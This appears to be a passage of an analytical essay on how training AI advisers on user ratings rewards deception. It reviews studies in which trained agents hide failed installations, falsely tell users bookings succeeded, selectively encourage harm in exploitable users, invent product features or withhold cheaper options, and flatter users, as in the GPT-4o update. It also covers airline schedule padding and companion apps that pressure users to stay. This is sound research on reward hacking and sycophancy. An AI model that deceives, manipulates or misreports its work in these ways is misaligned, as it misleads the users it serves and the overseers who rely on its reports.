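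The main theorem is that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best. This follows from the equation above. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a larger E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, a smaller E⁻, which is overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

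#### Hiding a failed installation

In one example, an AI agent's task is to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only the log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it while suppressing error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without suppression. But if a suppressed installation fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it.

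Whether the agent benefits from hiding the failure depends on how suspicious the rater is. Suppose skipping CUDA is worth 0, a failure the rater can see is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. These values are illustrative but fit the published results. A rater who sees no mention of CUDA assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the agent having skipped the package, so she values the run at −6p. Hiding the failure looks better to her than showing it if p is below a threshold of 5/6. Lang and colleagues calculated this threshold for a range of penalties, and their simulated agent changed its behaviour exactly where they predicted.

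The other example shows how suspicion can cause overjustification. The agent has to install NumPy, a Python package. A normal successful installation leaves no message, so the rater can't tell it from a skipped one. The agent can prove that it succeeded by producing a long log, which the rater would prefer not to read. If she doubts that no message means success, the long log still looks best to her.

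As a possible remedy, Lang and colleagues also tested telling the training algorithm exactly what the rater would believe after each log. The table compares this method with standard RLHF.

| Package and rater's belief | Chance that installation succeeds | Standard RLHF | RLHF that accounts for the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% sure that silence hides a failure | 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors |
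| CUDA: 90% sure that silence hides a failure | 10% | Installs openly | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy: 90% sure that silence means success | 50% | Skips it | Installs normally (best) |
| NumPy: 10% sure that silence means success | 50% | Produces the long log | Installs normally (best) |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and the remedy worked in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the remedy's success in the second CUDA case to luck. The rater can't tell whether errors were suppressed during a successful installation, so her choices don't show how much worse she would consider an installation with suppression. Even an algorithm that knows her beliefs can't recover a preference that never affects her choices. Outside a small simulation, developers wouldn't know raters' beliefs exactly, and those beliefs differ from person to person.

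An adviser gains by revealing a forgone result that is worse than the user imagines, while the agent gains by revealing its own result when it is better than the rater imagines. Lang and colleagues show in an appendix example that this incentive applies even to events the system can't influence. The policy hides bad luck and reveals good luck, even when revealing it has a downside. The woman's broken hip was also bad luck, and an assistant scored on her opinion of its advice would have a similar incentive to leave the other plan's cost out of her statement.

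But the theorem doesn't completely cover felt regret. If a rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, her errors would average out to zero, and the policy that looked best to her would also be the best. Yet hiding a forgone option can reduce regret even for a user like that. If the designer counted regret as part of the true value, an adviser that spared her regret by hiding the result could be the best policy by definition, and the hiding would not count as a failure under the theorem.

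### Training on simulated approval

Lang and colleagues' agent was a small mathematical model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behaviour in a language model. They repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, on conversations in which simulated users, also language models, had given a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

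In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on as if it hadn't tried to book yet, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea, for example because of the weather in New York.

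Questioning the trip is the closest any of these experiments comes to managing disappointment. When the assistant can't book the trip, it makes the trip seem less worthwhile. This became more common when Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. A comment about bad weather is sometimes good advice, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time can easily miss the problem. It would help to check whether the assistant mentions the weather as often when the booking succeeds.

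Williams and colleagues also tested a setting in which only a few users reward bad behaviour. Users talked to the chatbot about personal problems, and as few as 2% of them would give positive feedback when it encouraged them to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information about them and gave them this encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when it wasn't told that these users were gullible.

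A system with a regret-sensitive objective might learn to be selective in the same way. If it could predict who would enjoy learning a forgone result and who would suffer from it, it would score highest by telling only the first group. An auditor who asked for a forgone result might receive it and conclude that the system was open with everyone.

Standard safety tests missed the selective behaviour. When 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

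These experiments used simulated users and conversations of one or two turns. Training on up to ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harmful behaviour. The results therefore don't show whether a system would learn a longer strategy, such as giving a low forecast after the user has committed to an option and repeating it when the result arrives.

#### Do larger models exploit users more?

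The original experiments are two years old and used models far less capable than current ones. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but those models all belonged to one family. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) retested three of the four settings on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used a different training method and made half of the simulated users exploitable.

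They measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than other users, and compared this difference with the model's size. The table gives the rank correlations between the two. A value of 1 would mean that the difference always increased with model size, and −1 would mean that it always decreased.

| Setting | Correlation between size and exploitation |
|---|---|
| Users discuss an ongoing personal problem with a therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
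| Users ask a general chatbot whether to try something harmful | 0.81 |
| Users ask about politics | 0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer in the therapy setting and more exploitative in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from being more exploitative. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only when the researchers also stopped exploitable users from writing in a way that invited approval. Larger models seem better both at following explicit cues to be careful and at noticing from a person's writing what she wants to hear.

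In the therapy setting, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone didn't protect users. Eshuijs and colleagues think safety training helps because this kind of reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces. If a model almost never encourages harm, there is little harmful behaviour to strengthen. Safety training might protect less against withholding a forgone result, because leaving something out of a report is ordinary behaviour that there is no general reason to train against.

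The 11 models date from 2023 and 2024, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to the largest current models. Their simulated users are also a weak point, because when a second language model played the user and scored the same answers, its scores agreed poorly with the first model's. The harm scores, which came from a separate model, were more reliable. On 150 answers, they agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

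### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Simulated users in these experiments mostly judged the conversation without seeing its outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared such feedback with ratings given after an outcome. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each simulated customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three options. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about the features.

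The customer could choose one of the options or none, and another part of the simulation then produced the outcome. For training with immediate feedback, a language model playing the customer compared two chatbots' conversations and picked the chatbot that gave better service. For training with hindsight, it also saw the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each of the three tasks.

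They scored the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- −1 if the item didn't meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

In one example, a customer could choose among three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution wasn't specified. Buying the $1,438 television would score 1, and buying the $1,860 one would score 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

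The table gives average results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the shopping task. PPO and DPO are two common training methods. PPO uses a reward model to score new answers the model writes, while DPO trains it directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
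| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the AI was trained on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. With the restaurant and course advisers, which used a Llama 3 model, immediate satisfaction also rose while true utility fell. These results reflect the incentive to promise too much when users rate advice before they know the result.

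Hindsight helped even when the simulated outcomes were less accurate. True utility under PPO was 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 when a model ten times larger did. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation needn't reward deception, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised. For example, making a customer expect 8K resolution doesn't change what the simulation shows after the purchase.

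They also prove that a rating given after more of the consequences have occurred comes closer to one based on all of them. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the steps after the first N + 1 can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in value. When γ is 0.9, that limit is 31% if N is 10 and 4% if N is 30. The proof assumes the rater judges the value of what actually followed, so it doesn't cover a rater who becomes less satisfied on learning that an option she turned down was better.

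#### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people in the United States. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5 straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

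| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The differences in hindsight rating, true utility and returns were all large and statistically significant. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. The 200 participants shared only ten shopping scenarios, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than their number suggests, but hindsight training did consistently better across the scenarios.

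The regret rate is an imperfect measure of felt regret. Buyers learned about the item they had bought but not about the other two, so they could wish they had bought nothing but couldn't know whether another item would have been better. A return may reflect disappointment as much as regret. People who bought nothing received no further information and had nothing to return, so if the chatbot had talked someone out of buying a suitable television, neither her second rating nor the regret rate would have reflected the mistake.

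A chatbot could therefore reduce returns simply by discouraging purchases. The chatbot trained with hindsight didn't succeed that way, because its true utility was 0.43, and it would have been 0 if nobody had bought anything. True utility also reflects missed purchases, since a customer who leaves without a suitable television scores 0 when she could have scored 1. The researchers could calculate true utility because they knew every item's features. A company relying on customers' ratings and returns would have to check those features itself.

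#### What hindsight leaves out

Liang and colleagues call this kind of feedback partial hindsight, because it reveals how the chosen item turned out but not the others. They also tried oracle hindsight, which gives the rater all the information. In their graphs for the Llama 2 chatbot, partial hindsight reduces the mismatch between ratings and true utility, and oracle hindsight aligns the two. The study with people tested only partial hindsight.

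One of their examples shows what partial hindsight can miss. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three options had adjustable racks, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 machine met the requirement and didn't describe the others. The customer bought it, saying it was the only one she knew was suitable.

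She paid $180 more than she needed to, but partial hindsight would show her only that her dishwasher had adjustable racks, so she would have no reason to lower her rating. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information and attribute it to partial hindsight, which includes no observations of the other items. The chatbot also falsely claimed that no other option qualified.

This is the result that most resembles the argument about hiding forgone options, but it is a single conversation. The chatbot may simply have made a mistake, since small models often misread lists. A test of the explanation would compare how often chatbots leave out a cheaper suitable item after training with partial hindsight and after training with oracle hindsight. If partial hindsight rewards the omission, chatbots trained with it should leave the item out more often. Even then, the experiment would show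 the effect of ratings that ignore the forgone option, whereas a regret-sensitive objective would add a penalty when the user learned about that option.

### Reactions from real users

The experiments described above all trained on feedback from simulated people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reactions from real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could respond to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive one. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write messages that scored well on predicted Love reactions, helpfulness and safety.

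The experiment randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the AI system, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Giving predicted reactions a small weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. If users normally gave a Love reaction to one message in a thousand, the 28% increase would add about one reaction per 3,600 messages.

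The chatbot received more reactions, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Helpfulness fell further with the larger weight, while safety fell by similar amounts in both versions. The chatbot's tone also became noticeably more cheerful. People often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, and too much training on the predicted reactions produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Without a separate safety score, training on this reward model would encourage a chatbot to avoid unwelcome answers, even correct ones.

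Heart reactions are a poor measure of regret, because users usually give them before they know how the advice turned out. Continued use of the chatbot might be a better measure, since regretful customers tend to switch providers without complaining. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be active in their second week. But they caution that long-term signals such as continued use can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's answers than immediate reactions are.

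## What deployed services, recommenders and assistants show

Customers and investors judge airlines, listed companies and delivery services against expectations that those organisations help to set. The organisations' records show what happens when they can improve their scores by lowering expectations. Recommenders and AI assistants are closer to the adviser in the formal argument, because developers train many of them on users' reactions. But outsiders rarely know exactly how a deployed system is scored, and none of these cases proves that a regret-sensitive objective caused the behaviour.

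### Airlines that lengthen their schedules

Since 1987 the US Department of Transportation has required large domestic airlines to report how often their flights arrive on time. A flight counts as on time if it arrives less than 15 minutes after its scheduled time, and the airline chooses the schedule. An airline can improve its record either by getting passengers there sooner or by promising a later arrival (known as schedule padding).

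Forbes, Yuan and Lederman (2018), in *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?*, compared flights by the same airline on the same route in the same month of different years. Scheduled flight times were about 8 minutes longer in 2016 than in 1990. Actual flight times had also increased, but by less, so arrival delays fell even though passengers spent more time travelling.

An airline can have honest reasons to lengthen its schedule. Flights may be taking longer, and a passenger with a connection may prefer an arrival time that the airline usually meets. Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, tried to separate these reasons using the newsvendor problem, a model from inventory planning. A newsvendor has to weigh the sales lost by ordering too few papers against the waste of ordering too many. Similarly, an airline has to weigh late flights against the crew and passenger time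 wasted by scheduling too long a flight. If a minute of lateness costs the airline three times as much as a minute of earliness, it should schedule a duration that three-quarters of its past flights would have met.

In this model, a flight's scheduled duration can increase because it spends more time in the air or on the ground, because its actual duration varies more, or because the airline wants a higher chance of being on time. Zhang and colleagues call the last cause strategic padding. They applied the model to 43 million flights between 1997 and 2017, during which scheduled durations rose by 8.1%. Strategic padding accounted for more than 45% of the increase, and extra time on the ground for about as much. For the average airline and route, the gap between scheduled and actual duration grew from 1.6 to 5.3 minutes.

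The 45% depends on the model's assumption that any change in how an airline weighs late arrivals against early ones is strategic padding, whatever the reason. If late flights had become more expensive, for example because more passengers were missing connections, an airline would have had a good reason to allow more time, but the model would still have classed the extra minutes as strategic.

Better evidence comes from three airlines that newly came under the reporting rule, which Forbes, Lederman and Wither studied in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets* (2019). These airlines lengthened their schedules by 1.4 minutes on average. Airlines that had already been reporting added about 2.3 minutes on the routes where they competed with the newcomers, while actual flight times stayed the same. The longer schedules improved these competitors' on-time record by 15%. Such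 a small change can have this effect because a flight counts as on time if it is less than 15 minutes late, so adding two minutes to the schedule makes flights that would have been 15 or 16 minutes late count as on time.

The competitors already had to report their punctuality, so the change for them was that passengers could now compare it with another airline's. Their response suggests that airlines pad schedules partly to look good beside each other. One reason for doubt is that the rule covers only large airlines, so an airline may come under it because it has grown, and growth could also affect schedules.

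Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2015), in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, point out that the 15-minute threshold for counting a flight as late encourages airlines to concentrate on flights close to it. They found that airlines' responses varied with their internal practices. Publishing a score may therefore do little unless it affects what staff have reason to do. Training an AI system is more direct, because it adjusts the system itself to raise the score.

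Competition seems to limit padding. Zhang and colleagues found that airlines tended to shorten their scheduled flight times on a route when a competitor entered and lengthen them when one left. As in the formal argument, lowering expectations is riskier when people can choose another option, and passengers can see the scheduled time when they book.

The on-time record also counts a flight that arrives three hours late the same as one that arrives 20 minutes late, so it can improve while long delays become more common. Fortune (2025) described an analysis of more than 30 years of government flight data by Tabarrok, a Harvard researcher. Delays of three hours or more had become four times as common, while the official on-time figures had improved since 1987. Tabarrok put the average padding at 20 minutes, much more than the 8-minute increase that Forbes, Yuan and Lederman found. The 8-minute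 figure is probably more reliable because it comes from comparing like with like.

Padding may raise fares as well as take up passengers' time. In *To Pad or Not to Pad?*, Yimga (2022) estimated a model of supply and demand for air travel and found that padding goes with higher fares. Most of the increase came from airlines' higher costs, and less of it from airlines charging more for flights that look punctual. If so, padding is mainly an inefficiency, and it is less clear that airlines gain much from it as marketing.

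### Companies that beat lowered forecasts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and managers can influence those forecasts through what they disclose. Critics have long alleged that the two sides play a game in which analysts start with a high forecast and gradually lower it until the company can beat it. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, quote a 1998 *Business Week* article reporting that early forecasts for large American companies tended to be 5% to 8% above the final earnings.

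Richardson and colleagues tested whether this happens more when managers have more to gain from it. By the late 1990s, most companies barred their directors and officers from trading the company's shares in the weeks before results, so those who wanted to sell would usually do so soon after an announcement and would want the news to be a pleasant surprise. The study covered 53,653 quarterly results from 1984 to 2001 and compared quarters in which these insiders sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the announcement with quarters in which they didn't.

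| | Insiders were net sellers | Insiders were not net sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Result met or beat the final forecast | 66% | 54% |
| Forecast that started too high came down far enough for the result to meet or beat it | 27% | 21% |

The companies whose insiders sold were also larger, faster-growing and more often profitable, which could make good results more likely. Insider selling was still linked to beatable forecasts after the researchers adjusted for these and other differences.

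The study can't show what managers said to analysts, because the researchers didn't observe those conversations. Insiders may also have decided to sell only after better-than-forecast results pushed up the share price, without ever having tried to influence a forecast. A company can also beat a forecast by adjusting its accounts instead of the forecast. Researchers disagree about whether managers guide forecasts down more when they plan to sell, so the fall in forecasts before results is better established than the motive for it.

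The *Wall Street Journal* had described this game in 1991, so it was hardly a secret. In the earlier worked example, a falsely low forecast brought no benefit if the user ignored it. Yet Richardson and colleagues cite research suggesting that the market rewarded companies for beating the latest forecast regardless of how it had become so low. Knowing that a tactic exists may not protect people who can't tell which forecasts it has affected.

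### Promising a delivery time

*Sooner or Later?* describes how the retailer Collage.com changed the delivery times it promised customers before they bought, while its actual delivery speed stayed the same. Faster promises raised sales and profits, but customers returned more goods and fewer customers came back. The pattern resembles the earlier difference between immediate and later ratings, with the sale in place of the immediate rating.

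A food-delivery platform may have more to gain from caution. *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* reports that customers were more likely to order again, from the platform and from the same restaurant, when the food arrived earlier than estimated, and less likely when it arrived later. The paper concludes that a cautious estimate would gain more orders in the future than it would lose at the time. Perhaps the two businesses differ because people order dinner often, so a customer's next decision comes soon after the last delivery.

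These results show that delivery platforms could benefit from cautious estimates, but not whether they actually pad them. According to UCLA Anderson Review, competition leaves meal services little room to promise less than they can deliver, because customers can switch to one that promises faster delivery.

An AI assistant could be harder to check than any of these organisations. Researchers could measure schedule padding because every passenger on a flight sees the same schedule and the government records when the plane arrives. An assistant can give each user a different forecast in private, and often nobody records the result. It could also change its forecasts within one training run, whereas airlines lengthened their schedules over decades. But airline managers understand the on-time score and can plan around it, while an AI system has to come across a tactic during training before it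 can be reinforced. The size of the effect in airlines is therefore a poor guide to its size in AI systems.

### Options that a recommender never shows

People can rate only what a recommender shows them. If a travel site leaves out a better hotel at the same price, a guest who doesn't know about that hotel won't give a lower rating because of the omission.

This alone doesn't give the site a reason to hide the better hotel. If the site knew she would prefer that hotel, recommending it would earn a higher rating. But the other hotel might pay the site a larger commission. Or the site might not know which hotel would suit her, and then showing both could lead to regret.

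To illustrate with made-up numbers how regret could matter, suppose a site can show a customer one or both of two hotels. Each is equally likely to be worth 60 or 90 to her, whatever the other is worth, and the site can't tell which is better. If it shows both and one is better, she picks the better one 60% of the time. After her stay, she finds out how good the other hotel was. If it was better, regret reduces the value of her stay by half the difference. If the site shows only one hotel, she makes no comparison and so feels no regret.

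| | Average value of her stay | Average score after regret |
|---|---|---|
| Site shows both hotels | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| Site shows one hotel | 75 | 75 |

A site scored on the value of a traveller's stay would show her both hotels. If it were scored on how she feels afterwards, it would show only one unless she could pick the better hotel more than two times in three. When people can choose only slightly better than chance, giving them the choice therefore helps them a little but lowers the score based on their feelings.

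Designers also have ordinary reasons to show fewer options. Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems*, varied the number and quality of the films a recommender offered. A longer list of good films was more attractive, but choosing from it was harder, and people weren't necessarily more satisfied with the film they picked. A designer who shortened the list for this reason would be saving users effort without trying to control what they learn.

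The length of a list is therefore weak evidence of why it is short. Which options are missing is better evidence. A designer who wanted a manageable list would usually drop the weakest options, while a system that had learned to prevent regret would tend to drop strong runners-up. But two strong options are also hard to choose between, so dropping one could also be a way to make the choice easier. A better test would vary whether users later find out how the other options turned out. If the system dropped more runners-up when users would find out, making the choice easier wouldn't explain the difference.

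A recommender can also miss a better option by accident. If it never shows a hotel, it collects no ratings for it and may never discover that guests would have liked it. Missing the better hotel adds to the recommender's cumulative regret, the machine-learning measure, even though the guests feel no regret.

### Thumbs-ups for harmful conversations

AI assistants often invite users to rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) investigated how such ratings relate to harm. They first examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, which could leave a user with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really her own, or actions that didn't fit her values.

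To protect users' privacy, a language model graded the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human grader's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also caution against treating their rates as precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software development.

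Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720), the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018% (about 270), the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of these people had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

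Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares each group's share of thumbs-ups with the share in the whole set.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
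| Signs that the user had acted against her values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a value judgement that wasn't her own | Well below average |

Some people ended relationships or lost money after adopting a conspiracy theory that the assistant had supported. Most of them still believed it, so they had no reason to give a low rating. Training a system on these ratings would penalise harm that users recognised, but it would also reward some of the harm that they didn't.

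The contrast partly results from how the researchers identified the cases. They treated expressions of regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising. Suppose two people send an ex-partner the same AI-written message and both regret it. One returns to the conversation, complains and gives a thumbs-down. The other gives a thumbs-up before sending the message and never returns. The first conversation counts as actual harm with a low rating, and the second only as potential harm with a high one. The harm is the same, but the second person rated the conversation before regretting the message.

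High ratings for potentially harmful conversations also don't show that users preferred the harmful parts. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The pattern held across subjects, however, so it isn't simply that people rate conversations about relationships higher than those about software.

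These conversations also provide evidence about the earlier guess that handing a decision to an assistant could turn regret into disappointment. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant blamed it, but they also blamed themselves for not trusting their own judgement. Following advice therefore doesn't always prevent regret. How often it prevents regret is unknown, because the researchers could identify regret only when people expressed it.

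#### From ratings to training

Developers don't usually train an assistant on thumbs-ups alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers in RLHF, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, such as telling a user what to do when the decision depended on her values. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers and had the preference model pick the best from groups of different sizes. A larger group gives the model more influence over the choice.

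Selecting more strongly for answers that the preference model scored highly did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Although users rated such answers highly, the preference model neither strongly rewarded them nor did much to discourage them. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

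In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, rising sharply around June. Anthropic had recently released new models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. The trend therefore can't show that training on feedback made Claude worse.

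### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has said it used users' ratings to help train a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and started withdrawing it the following Monday.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the flattery worse.

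Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway because people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-ups, which answers people prefer and how much they use the product. So similar reactions helped train the model and helped OpenAI decide whether the training had worked. If users enjoy flattery, it will look like an improvement in such a trial.

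This is better evidence about the role of ratings than the Claude conversations are, because the company that trained the model names ratings as a likely cause. It still isn't an experiment, since OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report what happened when it removed only the ratings. Its explanation is also about pleasing users during the conversation, and doesn't mention regret or disappointment about what happened later.

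OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for flattery that users later resent. But if OpenAI asks users how satisfied they are once they know their results, it could reward the model for lowering their expectations and hiding better alternatives.

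### Companion apps that make leaving harder

Some AI products can gain by making users expect regret. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied how apps that offer a simulated friend or partner respond when users say goodbye. Some replies play on the fear of missing out. For example, a companion might say it was just about to tell the user a secret.

After such a reply, a user who leaves gives up something whose value she could learn only by staying. Similarly, people in the gambling experiments took more risks when they could see the result only by gambling. Curiosity may therefore keep her in the conversation as much as fear of regret does, and she may stay without enjoying it.

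An app that earns more when people stay longer gains from their worry about missing something, as a seller of postcode lottery tickets does. This is true whether a designer wrote the app's replies or a model learned them from data on how long people stayed. An app scored on how users felt after leaving would score higher by telling them that they had missed nothing, even when they had.

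## Ways to remove the incentive and what each gives up

A designer has to decide whether an adviser's score should include users' feelings before trying to stop the adviser from hiding alternatives or lowering expectations. If the score leaves feelings out, the adviser gains nothing by changing them. But the adviser would then ignore regret, an unpleasant feeling that users care about.

### Whether feelings belong in the score

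The case for counting regret begins with people's choices for themselves. Loomes and Sugden wrote in 1982 that they couldn't see why someone who feels regret would be irrational for consistently taking it into account. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, largely agrees, provided that people choose for themselves and can predict when and how strongly they will feel regret. Anticipating regret can also protect people. He cites a study in which drawing attention to the regret that might follow unsafe sex led to less risky behaviour over the next five months.

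In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, getting $50 with regret seems to differ from getting $50 without it, because it is reasonable to mind an unpleasant feeling. But getting $50 and knowing the truth also differs from getting $50 and not knowing it, because a person can reasonably prefer to know. A designer who adds regret to the outcome description on these grounds should therefore add knowledge too.

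Some designers want decision aids to reduce regret. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) argues that people want to avoid regret as well as get a good result, and that tools for high-risk decisions should measure how users feel. It suggests letting users direct the analysis and explore whatever worries them. It also warns that people may regret a bad result more if they relied on an opaque model and can't justify the decision. These proposals would reduce regret by improving how people decide, without hiding anything from them. But if a developer then trains the tool on the measurements of how users feel, the tool could also improve its scores by not telling users about the alternatives.

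*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents this argument as a fictional meeting at a technology company. A researcher proposes minimising the regret users report when they look back on what they did. The company's ethicist objects that people without regrets may not appreciate what they missed.

Another objection comes from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, whom Zeelenberg quotes. Howard held that preferences should depend on the futures a person faces, while regret concerns futures she didn't get. Zeelenberg replies that people don't choose to feel regret, so only what they do about it can be rational or irrational. That is a fair defence of the person who feels regret, but an adviser is choosing for somebody else. Zeelenberg doubts that people can predict one another's emotions accurately, since they aren't very good at predicting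 even their spouses' preferences.

An adviser that predicts nobody will tell the user how plan B turned out can also make that prediction come true by staying silent. Taking plan A to avoid regret then makes sense.

In the example with plans A and B, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because regret changes the advice only when the adviser or the user's choice affects what the user learns. A designer could therefore leave feelings out of the score that selects the plan and still have people write the bad news kindly. This gives up some benefits, because an adviser trained only on results would not be rewarded for learning which explanations help people stop blaming themselves.

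### Scoring what the user could have had

An objective can ignore feelings but still compare the outcome with the alternative by scoring full-information regret. This regret averages 35 if the user takes A and 25 if she takes B, so B scores better. Hiding B's result changes neither figure.

With perfect information, the user would average 85. Each plan's expected regret is 85 minus its own average, so the plans' expected regrets differ by 10, just as their average values do. Minimising expected full-information regret is therefore the same as maximising the expected result. Stating the goal as regret mainly helps in deciding when to give no advice.

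The travel recommender designed by Uğurel and Yabe uses it this way. The net value U of an outing is the enjoyment it brings minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term. The regret from recommending option k is

regret(k) = max U(j) − U(k),

where the maximum is over all the available options j. The recommender discards every option whose expected regret exceeds a limit, then suggests the highest-ranked of those that remain. If none remain, it stays silent and the traveller chooses alone. With a limit of 30, it would recommend plan B in the example, and with a limit of 20 it would recommend neither plan.

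Uğurel and Yabe tested the rule on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days. The recommenders learned the travellers' tastes for the first 59 days, and the results come from the last day.

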